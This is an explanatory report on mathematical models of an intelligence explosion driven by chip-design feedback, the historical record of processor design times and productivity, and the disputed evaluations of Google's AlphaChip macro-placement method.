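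Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed these models along with about a dozen others and was not convinced by Kurzweil's way of avoiding the infinity. One of Kurzweil's models gets its double exponential by assuming that resources for computing grow at a fixed rate, regardless of how much is known. Sandberg asked why those resources wouldn't grow faster as knowledge grew, since any such feedback would restore the singularity. He also noted that economists usually choose equations that exclude explosive growth. That choice is part of the reason their models lack singularities.

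Vinge gave no equations, so Sandberg modeled the idea in the natural way, with technology that improves exponentially and a doubling time that shortens as technology gets better. Whether that leads to a singularity or only to accelerating growth depends on exactly how the level of technology affects the doubling time. Sandberg thought a model that reaches infinity can still be useful. Newton's theory of gravity also has infinities, and they only mark where the theory stops applying. A growth model's value depends on how well it fits the part of the curve that people can observe.

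But a good fit to past data doesn't show that a trend will continue. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of human population figures and, as Li and colleagues recount, dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth fell below the curve after about 1970, because the hyperbola left out whatever later made people have fewer children. Anyone who fits a hyperbola to chip performance should expect the same problem and ask what sets the pace of the feedback.

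### Ord's model of generations

A better chip design doesn't speed up research until a factory has turned it into hardware, whereas in Moravec's equations every improvement helps the researchers at once. The philosopher Toby Ord includes this delay in the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and compares it with the delay when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap before the microphone can pass it on. Those steps are too short for most listeners to notice, but the equivalent steps in hardware last for years.

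The model follows a feedback loop round, one turn at a time.

1. Performance starts at some level *A*₀.
2. The first turn of the loop takes a time *T*₁, during which performance stays where it is. Then the new generation arrives and performance jumps to *A*₁.
3. The next turn takes *T*₂ and ends with a jump to *A*₂, and so on.
4. The *n*th generation therefore arrives at time *T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ.

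Performance plotted over time forms a staircase. Ord calls *T*ₙ the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. For chips, it is the time between one generation coming into use and the next generation that it helped design coming into use, which may be much longer than the gap between a company's product launches.

Generation time is different from doubling time, which also depends on how much each generation improves. Ord defines the doubling time of the *n*th generation as

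*D*ₙ = *T*ₙ / log₂(*A*ₙ/*A*ₙ₋₁).

A one-year generation that doubles performance and a two-year generation that quadruples it both have a doubling time of one year, so for most purposes they are equally good. They lead to different futures if the pattern changes, however, because engineers can shorten the doubling time either by completing each generation sooner or by increasing performance more in each one.

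A hypothetical firm takes two years to produce each generation of chips. The first generation multiplies chip speed by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. By Ord's formula, the doubling times are two years, one year, six months and three months, exactly as in Yudkowsky's series. But when the fourth generation arrives in year 8, performance has grown only about 33,000-fold, and it will still be finite in year 80. Someone who looked only at the doubling times would expect a singularity, but there can't be one if every generation takes two years.

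Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Growth is singular if and only if two things are both true:

- the generation times, added together for ever, have a finite sum;
- performance has no ceiling, so that enough generations would take it past any level.

He calls the first condition, that the generation times have a finite sum, the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradox in which a runner completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. The proof is short. If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, the total is finite. If performance has a ceiling, even infinitely many generations can't raise it past that ceiling. When both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish before a fixed date and carry performance past every level.

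Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose generation times shrink in proportion to 1/*n*: two years, one year, eight months, six months. The first two match Yudkowsky's series, but the sum of these times grows without limit. Reaching year 10 takes 83 generations, and there is no singularity however much each generation improves the chips. If the times shrink in proportion to 1/*n*² instead, the sum is finite, and growth is singular even if each generation adds only a fixed amount of speed.

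In Ord's model, a runaway can happen even if the advance from each machine to the next stays the same size or shrinks somewhat, whereas the usual picture has the advances growing. The runaway depends almost entirely on generation times getting shorter, which people can measure in hardware.

The theorem also avoids a problem with choosing a scale. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, observed that chess programs' ratings rose roughly linearly for thirty years while computing power grew exponentially, and therefore doubted that machine design would explode. Ord replies to arguments of this kind that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on the scale, but taking a logarithm can't turn an unlimited quantity into a limited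 one. Chip researchers have less trouble choosing a scale than most, since operations per second are a natural unit, though they still have to agree on which operations to count.

### What a minimum generation time does

Manufacturing sets a minimum time for each generation of chips, however good the designers are. Infinitely many generations therefore can't fit into a finite time, so singular growth is impossible. If the minimum were six months, for example, at most twenty generations would fit into ten years.

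Other models lead to the same result. Li and colleagues studied a continuous version in which today's rate of progress depends on what the technology could do some fixed time ago. Any fixed delay, however short, prevented the singularity, and the fastest growth still possible was a double exponential. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, another 2026 paper, has a related finding in its delayed-feedback model, where the delay becomes the limit in one regime as research speeds up. All of these models assume a delay, so their agreement is not evidence that real delays can't shrink. That depends on factories, and better manufacturing methods could shorten the minimum delay, perhaps by a lot. To permit a singularity, they would have to keep shortening it towards zero.

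Real chip projects also advance in less distinct steps, because teams overlap and a firm can move its simulations to newer computers halfway through a project. Projects therefore get part of the benefit of newer chips early, which shortens the effective generation time, but no team can use a chip before it exists. A software feedback loop could run many times within one hardware generation, and chip data would not show it.

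A minimum generation time does not prevent very fast growth. For example, generations could last two years, one year, and then six months each, with every generation doubling performance.

| Time | Two-year schedule | Generations shrinking to six months |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Year 3 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Year 3½ | 2 times | 8 times |
| Year 4 | 4 times | 16 times |
| Year 5 | 4 times | 64 times |
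| Year 6 | 8 times | 256 times |
| Year 10 | 32 times | 65,536 times |

By year 4 the chips are 16 times as fast as at the start, compared with 4 times on the old schedule. After that, their speed quadruples every year. Growth is faster than exponential only while the generations are getting shorter. Once they settle at six months, growth becomes exponential again, with speed doubling four times as often as on the old schedule.

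Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion could well go through these phases. At first human research sets the pace and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and growth accelerates. Growth then continues as a faster exponential until it levels off at physical or other limits. He does not find the lack of a singularity reassuring. If AI made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of change, and people would have a tenth of the time to deal with it.

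### Telling the patterns apart

Vinge's hypothesis requires a speed-up that repeats, but not singular growth. If AI halved the hardware cycle once and the new chips did not shorten the next cycle, the outcome would fit the speed-up he expected but not the repetition. If cycles kept getting shorter until they reached a minimum length, the outcome would fit both until that point.

The more steeply the times between generations fall, the fewer generations are needed to distinguish acceleration from a steady pace. Li and colleagues calculated this number for an ideal observer who knows the starting pace and must decide whether arrivals are steady or speed up by a known factor each time. In their model, the waiting times vary randomly around an average. The observer needs about (12*z*²)^(1/3) × *ℓ*^(−2/3) waiting times, where *ℓ* is the natural logarithm of the speed-up per step and *z* is 1.645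 for a 5% chance of error in either direction.

For chips, the formula gives about four generations if each takes half as long as the last. If each takes only 10% less time, it gives about fourteen, or some fifteen years if the first takes two. The formula is most accurate when the speed-up per generation is small, so the figure of four is rough. Chip projects probably vary less than the waiting times in the model, which would reduce the number of generations needed. But more may be needed because projects differ in difficulty, and nobody knows in advance the starting pace or how much faster each generation will be.

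The table shows the simplest version of each pattern, starting from a two-year generation and assuming that every generation doubles performance. The exact numbers matter less than whether the times stay level, drop once, drop repeatedly and then stop, or keep dropping. A fall to a minimum and singular growth have the same first three generation times, so nobody can distinguish them until the fourth. If later generations less than doubled performance, the generation times could still match any of these rows while performance grew more slowly than the row implies.

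| Pattern | Successive generation times, in years | Performance at year 4 | Growth afterwards | First generation that differs from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 4 times | Doubles every two years | – |
| One-off speed-up | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 8 times | Doubles every year | Second |
| Acceleration to a floor | 2, 1, ½, ½, ½ … | 16 times | Fourfold every year | Third |
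| Singular growth | 2, 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … | Past every finite level | None: the series ends at year 4 | Fourth |

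## Measuring design time and its historical trend

Chip firms announce launch dates and transistor counts, but they seldom reveal when a project started, how many people worked on it or how much of the design was new. The available measures of design speed are therefore incomplete, and the choice of measure can determine whether design appears to be getting faster or slower.

### Four ways to measure design speed

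Calendar design time matters most for a feedback loop, because a new chip can't help anyone until it exists. But this measure doesn't account for difficulty. If a team spends three years on a chip a thousand times as complex as one that used to take three years, calendar time shows no progress. The start date is also vague, since architects may sketch ideas for a year before the firm funds a project. Time that another team spent earlier on blocks used in the chip isn't counted either.

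Engineer-years per chip measure the labor that goes into a design but not how long the design takes. Two hundred engineers working for two years and one hundred working for four both come to 400 engineer-years, although the larger team finishes two years sooner. The figure also leaves out work done by outside firms that supply ready-made blocks under license. A company that starts licensing half of each chip's design will look about twice as efficient, even if its own engineers work as they did before.

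Copied circuitry inflates the number of transistors designed per engineer-year, even though this measure seems to account for difficulty. An engineer who doubles the memory on a chip adds an enormous number of transistors but does very little new design. Numetrics, a company that measured design productivity for chip firms, objected that neither transistor counts nor gate counts reflect how complex a chip is, since analog circuits are typically harder to design than digital ones. Transistor counts also don't measure usefulness. *Design* (2001), a chapter of the industry's International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), cites a notorious "law" of consumer electronics that transistor counts rise exponentially while the value of the system rises linearly.

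Release cadence is the easiest measure to observe but probably the most misleading, because a firm can release chips more often by adding teams, without shortening any project. A firm that releases a chip every *R* years and spends *D* years on each has *D*/*R* projects running at once, so a firm with three-year projects and yearly releases has three.

Nvidia's move to yearly releases, for example, is not evidence that its design times have fallen. The company introduced new data-centre architectures in 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024, and then began yearly releases. The 2025 release, Blackwell Ultra, was an upgrade of the 2024 architecture, and the next new architecture, Rubin, followed in 2026, so new architectures were still two years apart. In March 2025 Nvidia also named Feynman as its architecture for 2028, with three other releases due before it. Nvidia's design times may have fallen, but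 it doesn't publish them.

The same caution applies to university projects. Wang cites a group that completed eleven tape-outs of RISC-V processors in five years, an average of one every five and a half months. But the designs could overlap and build on one another, so this average isn't necessarily the time it took to design a processor.

Extra design teams speed up a feedback loop less than the release cadence suggests. If each project takes three years, this year's chip can help from the start only on projects that will finish three years from now. For projects already under way, the chip arrives after architects have made most of the big decisions.

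### Wang's objection to speed ratios

Wang argues that the speedup in hardware development over the past forty years is undefined unless the projects being compared have similar deliverables, complexity, team sizes, technology and acceptance standards. Historical projects differ in all five. He thinks the public record supports a weaker conclusion, that engineers have shortened many particular feedback loops, such as the time between changing a design and seeing it run in simulation.

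The acceptance standard is the easiest of these to overlook. A team can always shorten its design time by checking less before tape-out, but the errors it misses lead to a respin or a faulty product months later.

Wang proposes measuring the time to an accepted change instead. The clock starts when an engineer has both a request for a change and fixed requirements for the result. It stops when the current version of the design has passed every required check and the people responsible have approved it.

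Wang gives the example of an engineer adding a stage to a buffer that passes data between two parts of a chip, so that a slow signal no longer limits the clock speed. A program could write the new code in minutes, and the code could pass the old tests. But if the receiver suddenly stops accepting data, the new buffer may already have taken in an item it has no room to store. The old tests would miss this if they never made the receiver stall. Wang's measure counts design time until somebody has checked for lost data, confirmed that the buffer still handles one item per clock cycle, and analysed the timing of the new physical layout.

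He adds rules to keep results from looking better than they are. Changes that never pass must stay in the statistics, because an average over successes alone would favour a tool that gives up on hard cases. Reports of the time should also include how often changes succeeded, how much human work and computing they took, and how many faults people found afterwards. Time alone isn't enough to rank two teams with different standards.

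The proposal is sound, but Wang has not yet applied it to real projects, and he notes that no comparable public series exists. The proposal also measures the time each design change takes rather than the time to design a whole chip. If each change took half as long but a new chip needed twice as many changes, the chip would take just as long to design.

A test of Vinge's hypothesis needs to measure design time in calendar time, preferably from the start of a project to the tape-out of the version that goes into production. If the measurement ended at an earlier tape-out, a team could look fast by sending an unfinished design to the factory. The test should also report effort, the share of the design that is new and the number of respins, to show what kind of project was timed.

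### Well-known processors since 1970

Firms have disclosed enough about a few famous chips to give a rough history of design time. Launch dates are much easier to find than tape-out dates, so the times below run until launch and include the first manufacture and testing.

| Chip | Work began | Launch or first use | Time taken | Transistors | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | April 1970 | November 1971 | 19 months | 2,300 | A handful |
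| Intel 8086 | May 1976 | June 1978 | 25 months | 29,000 | Not known |
| Intel 80386 | 1982 | October 1985 | 3–4 years | 275,000 | Not known |
| Intel Pentium | 1989 | March 1993 | About 4 years | 3.1 million | 200 at peak |
| Intel Pentium Pro | 1990 | November 1995 | About 5 years | 5.5 million | More than 400 at peak |
| Google's first TPU | 2013 | 2015 | 15 months | Not disclosed | Not known |
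| AMD's first Zen processor | 2012 | March 2017 | 4–5 years | 4.8 billion | About 300 |
| Nvidia Xavier | About 2014 | January 2018 | About 4 years | 9 billion | More than 2,000 |

Design time roughly doubled between the 1970s and the mid-1990s, while transistor counts rose more than a thousandfold. It has shown no obvious trend since then. By the usual rule of thumb, today's leading-edge chips take roughly two to four years from start to launch, within the older range or slightly below it.

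These are mostly ambitious new designs, because those are the ones people write histories about. Revising an existing processor takes much less time. Google's TPU, an accelerator for neural networks, was new but deliberately simple. It did one kind of arithmetic, plugged into ordinary servers and used a manufacturing process that was no longer the newest. So a firm could finish a project quickly well before AI agents could design anything, if it settled for a less ambitious design.

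The 4004 also shows how much measured design time depends on the start date. Federico Faggin began the circuit design in April 1970, but other Intel engineers had worked out the architecture in 1969. Counting from 1969 would add more than six months to the project's nineteen months.

### The design productivity gap

In the mid-1990s the industry expected design to become the bottleneck, an obstacle Vinge had named in 1993. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) reproduced a chart from March 1996 that showed chip complexity growing by about 60% a year and designer productivity by about 20%. William Spencer, who ran the US industry's research consortium SEMATECH, expected design costs, team sizes and design times to be major barriers to growth by the end of the century.

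Engineers called the difference the design productivity gap. Sources differ on its size. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, gives SEMATECH's 1997 annual growth rates as about 40% for manufacturing capability and 20% for design. A quantity that grows 60% a year doubles every eighteen months, while one that grows 40% a year doubles roughly every two years.

If the number of transistors on a chip grows 60% a year and designers' productivity grows 20%, the effort needed to design every transistor afresh rises by a factor of 1.6/1.2, or about 1.33, each year. To keep the same schedule, the team would have to be about eighteen times as large after a decade. If transistor counts grow 40% a year instead, it would have to be nearly five times as large.

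Teams on ordinary projects grew much more slowly than forecast. *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (Foster, 2020) analysed surveys in which the average number of design engineers at a project's peak rose by about 3% a year from 2007 to 2020. That is an increase of less than 50% in thirteen years, while even the milder forecast implied more than a sevenfold increase. The number of verification engineers rose faster, by 6.8% a year, and more than doubled.

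Reuse explains much of the difference. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity*, a manager at Synopsys estimated that a chip had perhaps 20 blocks in 2010, half of them reused, and 60 blocks in 2020, with 70% reused. By that estimate, the number of new blocks rose only from 10 to 18 while the total tripled. Better tools and stricter layout rules also helped. An engineer at Cadence, another EDA firm, credited such rules with raising productivity by 30–40% while increasing chip area by less than 1%.

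Ron Collett, who headed Numetrics, wrote in *The rise and fall of productivity* (2010) that designers' productivity was rising in absolute terms but falling relative to chip complexity. His evidence was that design teams kept growing, and he reasoned that they would have stayed flat if productivity had kept pace. But a firm may also enlarge a team to finish sooner, so growing teams alone don't show that productivity fell behind. A decade later, Semiconductor Engineering reported that average team size was essentially flat, while a Cadence manager quoted in the same article saw teams growing on leading-edge chips. Both could be right, since most projects are not at the leading edge.

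Foster expected the trouble to move to verification, where he thought effort was growing at a double exponential rate. Neither staffing nor schedules show such growth. Siemens reported that verification took an average of 49% of project time in 2007 and 56% in 2010 and 2012. Its *Part 8*, a post on the 2014 survey, gives 57% for that year. By 2026 the share was about half. Verification did take more people, though. ITRS engineers counted two verification engineers for every designer on microprocessor teams in 2001, and by 2020 Foster found that five to one was not unusual for processors. Neither measure includes the computers that run the checks, whose use may have grown far more.

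### Estimates of design cost

ITRS engineers called the cost of design "the greatest threat to continuation of the semiconductor roadmap". They estimated that designing a chip for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million in 2001, and that it would have cost $342 million without the improvements in design technology since 1993.

That is a 23-fold saving in eight years. Productivity growth of 20% a year would have produced about a fourfold saving. Part of the difference may come from the choice of chip, but the method is also weak. *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (2016) describes the roadmap's model as assigning each new tool a productivity gain that engineers either forecast or calibrated. The calculation estimates what a design would cost if the tools helped as much as people assumed, so it isn't evidence that they did.

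The most widely repeated recent estimates of the cost of designing an advanced chip come from the consultancy International Business Strategies. In the late 2010s it put the cost at $28.5 million at the 65-nanometre node, $51 million at 28 nanometres, $298 million at 7 and $542 million at 5. From 65 to 5 nanometres the cost rose nineteenfold in about fifteen years, or roughly 22% a year.

The rise in design costs is probably real, because newer nodes have more design rules and are used for bigger chips, but the dollar estimates are less trustworthy. In 2020 the same consultancy estimated $217 million for a 7-nanometre design and $416 million for a 5-nanometre one, each about a quarter less than its earlier estimate. The estimates also include software and assume an elaborate product. Esperanto Technologies, a start-up, designed a 7-nanometre processor with 24 billion transistors after raising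 about $124 million in total, less than half of the consultancy's original estimate for one design. Costs also rise with wages, licence fees and the ambition of the design, so a more expensive design did not necessarily take longer.

### What the Wilson surveys measure

The nearest thing to a regular public record is a survey of chip engineers about their projects, which has run since 2007. The Wilson Research Group conducts it for Siemens EDA, and formerly did so for Mentor, which Siemens bought. The relevant questions are whether the first silicon was good enough for production and whether the project finished on schedule.

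In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Foster, Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist, put the historical rate of first-time silicon success at around 30% and the share of late projects at about two-thirds. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* gives the share of late projects in 2022. For 2026, Siemens EDA reported only that most projects were late.

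| Survey | First-silicon success | Behind schedule | How the survey found respondents | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% | Industry lists | Foster |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% | Industry lists | Semiconductor Engineering; SemiWiki |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% | Sample provider | Semiconductor Engineering |
| 2026 | 5% | "Most" | Sample provider | Siemens EDA |

The fall from 24% to 14% coincides with a change in how the researchers recruited respondents. Until 2022 they recruited people from industry lists, including the members of Siemens's own training site. From 2024 they used a firm that supplies screened respondents. According to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, this broadened participation but meant that results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Some of the fall may therefore come from asking different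 people. The declines from 32% to 24% and from 14% to 5% each compare surveys that used the same recruitment method.

The latest figure, 5%, represents about 16 of the 320 respondents from custom-chip projects in the 2026 survey. This sample is too small to distinguish 4% from 6%, but large enough to distinguish either from 14%.

The kind of project also changed. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster wrote that the decline was especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. If newcomers make up more of the sample, the average can fall even while experienced firms do as well as before. Foster does not claim to have found a single cause, but he thinks the 2026 result is more than a bad year because success had stayed within a fairly stable range for most of two decades,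 according to Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

Siemens EDA sells verification tools and benefits if chip firms worry about verification, so there is reason to be wary of its interpretation. But it probably didn't invent the numbers to sell its tools, because they show worse results after customers had bought those tools for decades.

Neither question covers how long a project took, which is the more serious problem for the history of design time. Lateness is measured against a project's plan, so a chip that was planned for 18 months and took 24 is late, even though it was finished faster than one that was planned for 40 months and took 40. If managers respond to better tools by planning shorter projects, more projects can run late while design time falls.

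The fall in the success rate from about 30% to 5% affects the hardware cycle because many more chips now need at least one respin. Some firms may choose this deliberately, sending a design out early and using the first silicon to find the remaining faults. Their time to first tape-out would then look better than their time to a working product.

### The Pentium and Xavier compared

Intel's Pentium and Nvidia's Xavier, a chip for self-driving cars that came 25 years later, each took about four years to design. The public data on both projects is unusually complete. Nvidia said more than 2,000 engineers worked on Xavier over that time, while Intel's team grew to about 200.

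Multiplying team size by project duration gives 800 engineer-years for the Pentium and 8,000 for Xavier. Both totals are too high because teams start small, but the ratio between them is right if the two teams grew similarly.

| | Pentium (1993) | Xavier (2018) | Xavier relative to Pentium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to launch | About 4 years | About 4 years | The same |
| Engineer-years, at most | 800 | 8,000 | 10 times |
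| Transistors | 3.1 million | 9 billion | 2,900 times |
| Transistors per engineer-year | 3,900 | 1.1 million | 290 times |
| The same, if only 30% of Xavier was new | 3,900 | 340,000 | 87 times |

The last line applies the 70% reuse that the Synopsys manager estimated for chips of about that time. That figure is a guess for Xavier, whose graphics unit came from an existing Nvidia architecture. The calculation also generously treats every transistor in the Pentium as new.

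Normalising design time for complexity means estimating how long Xavier would have taken at the Pentium team's pace of 3,900 transistors per engineer-year. Nvidia's 2,000 engineers took four years. At the Pentium pace, they would have needed more than 1,100 years, or about 350 counting only the 30% of transistors that were new.

Depending on the measure, design became 290 times faster, 87 times faster, or no faster, which illustrates Wang's objection. The standards for accepting a finished design also differed. In 1994 a mathematician, Thomas Nicely, found that the Pentium sometimes divided numbers wrongly, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Chip firms then made much more use of formal proofs for arithmetic circuits. By the standard of a chip meant to steer a car, the Pentium was unfinished when Intel launched it, so its design took longer than four years.

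The growth rates are more informative than the ratios. Between the two chips, transistor counts grew by about 38% a year and transistors per engineer-year by 25%, or 20% after allowing for reuse. Those rates are close to SEMATECH's 40% and 20%. So the productivity gap may have occurred at the leading edge after all, and firms made up for it by hiring and by reusing old designs. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found similar growth in effort across chip research as a whole. But one pair of chips can't establish that the gap occurred, and Nvidia's 2,000 engineers probably included people who wrote software, in which case output per hardware designer grew faster than these figures suggest.

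### Steady design times, larger chips

On this evidence, calendar design time for ambitious processors rose from about two years in the 1970s to four or five years in the mid-1990s, and has since held roughly steady or fallen slightly. Output per engineer rose greatly over the whole period.

Designers' productivity has clearly risen. Collett and Foster disagreed about whether designers were keeping pace with complexity, but both thought productivity was growing. Reuse cannot explain the whole increase, since an 87-fold gain remains even when 70% of Xavier's transistors are excluded. The rate of growth is much less certain because it depends on which transistors and which team members are counted.

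The finding about calendar time is weaker. It rests on a handful of famous chips with vague start dates and a rule of thumb about current projects. Semiconductor Engineering stated in 2020 that design time had shortened, but gave no figure. Data this poor could easily hide a 25% reduction in design time since the 1990s, and recent AI-assisted projects may already have broken the pattern.

A sustained acceleration would be easier to detect. If a generation had taken four years in 1993 and each later one had taken 10% less time than the one before, a new design would have taken about eighteen months by 2018. Zen and Xavier took four years or more, and the TPU was fast because Google kept it simple. Yet the feedback loop from computers to chip design operated throughout this period. Engineers in 2018 designed chips on machines thousands of times more powerful than those of 1989 and still needed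 about four years.

Faster computers and better tools may still have helped, because design time is partly a business decision. In 2001, ITRS engineers estimated that, at the rate clock speeds were then rising, each week of design time was equivalent to about 1% in speed. A chip that came out six months late therefore had to be nearly 30% faster just to match its rivals. This gives a firm good reason to fix the launch date first and then put as much into the chip as its engineers can finish. When tools improve, the firm can release a more ambitious chip on the same date.

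If firms treat AI the same way, output per engineer could double while design time stayed the same, and the benefit would have to show up in how much better each new chip is than the last.

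## Judging AI tools that optimise one step of chip design

Before AI agents attempted whole chips, AI tools for chip design mostly worked on a single step. The best known and most disputed is Google's AlphaChip, which arranges the large components in a chip's layout. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, reported that it did in under six hours what took human engineers months. Later tests found that ordinary software often did the job better with far less computing. The method dates from 2020, so the dispute is largely history, but it illustrates nearly every mistake a reader could make about such a claim.

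### How AlphaChip places components

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block of Google's TPU contains up to a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, the small logic gates. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. Poor placement leads to long wires, which slow signals and waste power, or to congestion, where more wires must cross a region than will fit.

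Placement programs usually estimate the wire a connection needs as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around its end points:

(largest *x* − smallest *x*) + (largest *y* − smallest *y*).

A computer can add this up over a whole block almost instantly. A proper evaluation can take up to 72 hours, because commercial software has to place the standard cells, route the wires and check the timing. An engineer may therefore get only about ten tries a month. Trying every arrangement is impossible, because there are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to put 1,000 components on a grid of 1,000 cells, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ positions in Go.

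AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network makes choices, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that scored well.

1. The program lays a grid over the block, typically about 30 cells by 30, and sorts the macros from largest to smallest.
2. For each macro in turn, the network assigns a probability to every cell that still has room, and the program picks a cell at random using those probabilities.
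3. After the last macro, a simpler method places clusters of standard cells as if springs connected them.
4. The program scores the layout as −(wire length + *λ* × congestion + *γ* × density), where *λ* and *γ* are fixed weights.
5. It adjusts the network and starts again with an empty grid.

The network needs tens of thousands of scored layouts to learn from, so the score is a quick estimate. Engineers call the quantity in brackets the proxy cost because it stands in for the real evaluation. For the main results, the Google team first trained the network for 48 hours on 20 other TPU blocks, a stage called pre-training, and then ran it for up to six hours on each new block.

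### What Google reported in 2021

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with the ones Google's engineers made for the previous TPU. Lower values are better in every column.

| Block | Wire length, AI relative to humans | Power, AI relative to humans | Worst timing miss in picoseconds, AI / humans | Sum of timing misses in nanoseconds, AI / humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
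| 1 | +0.3% | −4% | 84 / 136 | 23.3 / 47.6 |
| 2 | −6.1% | −12% | 59 / 75 | 170 / 98.1 |
| 3 | +0.3% | −3% | 11 / 18 | 2.2 / 0.2 |
| 4 | −2.3% | +2% | 52 / 58 | 0.7 / 17.9 |
| 5 | −3.7% | +2% | 68 / 107 | 141 / 97.2 |

The two sets of layouts are about equally good, except on block 2, where AlphaChip's layout used much less power. The remarkable part of the claim was the time. The team also tested RePlAce, an academic program that ran in under an hour on one processor, and judged its layouts unusable for three of the five blocks.

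### The first retest and Google's reply

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method on public designs in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They used the code that Google had released and reconstructed parts that it had left out. The weights in the score were also uncertain, because the 2021 paper gave 0.01 for both, while Google engineers advised the group to use 0.5.

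In one study, AlphaChip generally did worse than human experts, a commercial placement tool from Cadence, and simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer of the harmful ones as it goes on. Annealing ran for 12.5 hours on 320 parallel processes. AlphaChip had no pre-training and used eight graphics processors (GPUs), with 26 processes generating trial layouts.

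In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) combined these results with an unpublished internal Google study of 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits. He reported that AlphaChip's estimated wire length was about 20% worse on the public circuits. He also pointed out that the six hours excluded pre-training, and that Google had not described the human designers' effort or broken down the design time by stage.

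In September 2024 Google published an addendum to its paper and released network weights pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. According to Markov, the addendum's new results covered only one further TPU block, which Google kept secret. Two months later, in *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) objected that the San Diego group had not tested Google's method at all. They said the group had skipped pre-training, used 26 layout-generating processes instead of 512 and eight GPUs instead of 16, and stopped training too early. It had also used 45- and 12-nanometre designs, although Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres. On Ariane, an open processor design, the network needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the result it reached in six hours with pre-training.

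These were reasonable objections, though Google's code repository had stated in 2023 that the pre-trained model could not be shared. Goldie and colleagues also reported a blind comparison from May 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. This is the best evidence that AlphaChip can beat strong tools, but Google published neither the layouts nor their measurements.

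Nobody in the dispute was neutral. Kahng had helped write RePlAce. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and colleagues revealed that he had also co-written the unpublished Google study he cited as separate evidence. Google's reviewers had refused to publish it because they thought its data did not support its conclusions. Markov also alleged misconduct, which the Google authors denied. *Nature* investigated, then removed its warning from the paper and published the addendum instead of a correction.

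### The retest with Google's weights

The release of the weights made a fairer test possible. In a 2025 update, Cheng and colleagues started from Google's pre-trained network, trained it for twice the recommended number of rounds, and used 256 layout-generating processes. They added designs for an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. On Google's 7-nanometre version of Ariane, they got a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the reference result of 0.787 in Google's repository, so they were probably running the method properly.

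Annealing still produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine main tests, though AlphaChip had a smaller total of timing misses in six. Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires in eight. The table gives the results for BlackParrot, an open four-core processor, at 45 nanometres. The computing figures count one GPU as ten processors and leave out Google's pre-training.

| Method | Total wire length | Running time | Computing, in processor-hours |
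|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip without pre-training | 47.8 m | 57 hours | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip with Google's weights | 33.2 m | 64 hours | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 m | 11 hours | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 m | 19 minutes | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 25.9 m | Under 12 hours | – |
| Cadence's placer | 23.1 m | 20 minutes | 2.6 |

Pre-training shortened AlphaChip's wires here by 31%, so Google was right that it matters. But the wires were still 43% longer than those from Cadence's placer, which used about one eight-thousandth of the computing. On the smaller Ariane designs, pre-training made little difference. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reported that Google had advised users to pre-train on their own blocks. When Cheng and colleagues also tried that on Ariane, they got worse proxy costs than with Google's weights.

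Goldie and colleagues had also objected to comparisons with commercial software that was released after their method and might have borrowed from it. The 2025 update addresses this by testing Cadence's 2019 version, which predates AlphaChip's first publication. It produced 13% shorter wires than AlphaChip on the 7-nanometre academic version of Ariane.

The proxy cost was a weak guide to results after routing. Cheng and colleagues took 30 fairly good layouts of one design and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking after routing. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for both timing measures. Leaving out bad layouts lowers such figures, an objection Goldie and colleagues raised to a similar test in 2023, but an optimiser has to choose among good layouts, so this is the range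 that matters. The sum of timing misses also varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than half its average over nine runs on the same design. If TPU blocks behave similarly, the timing columns in the 2021 results deserve little weight.

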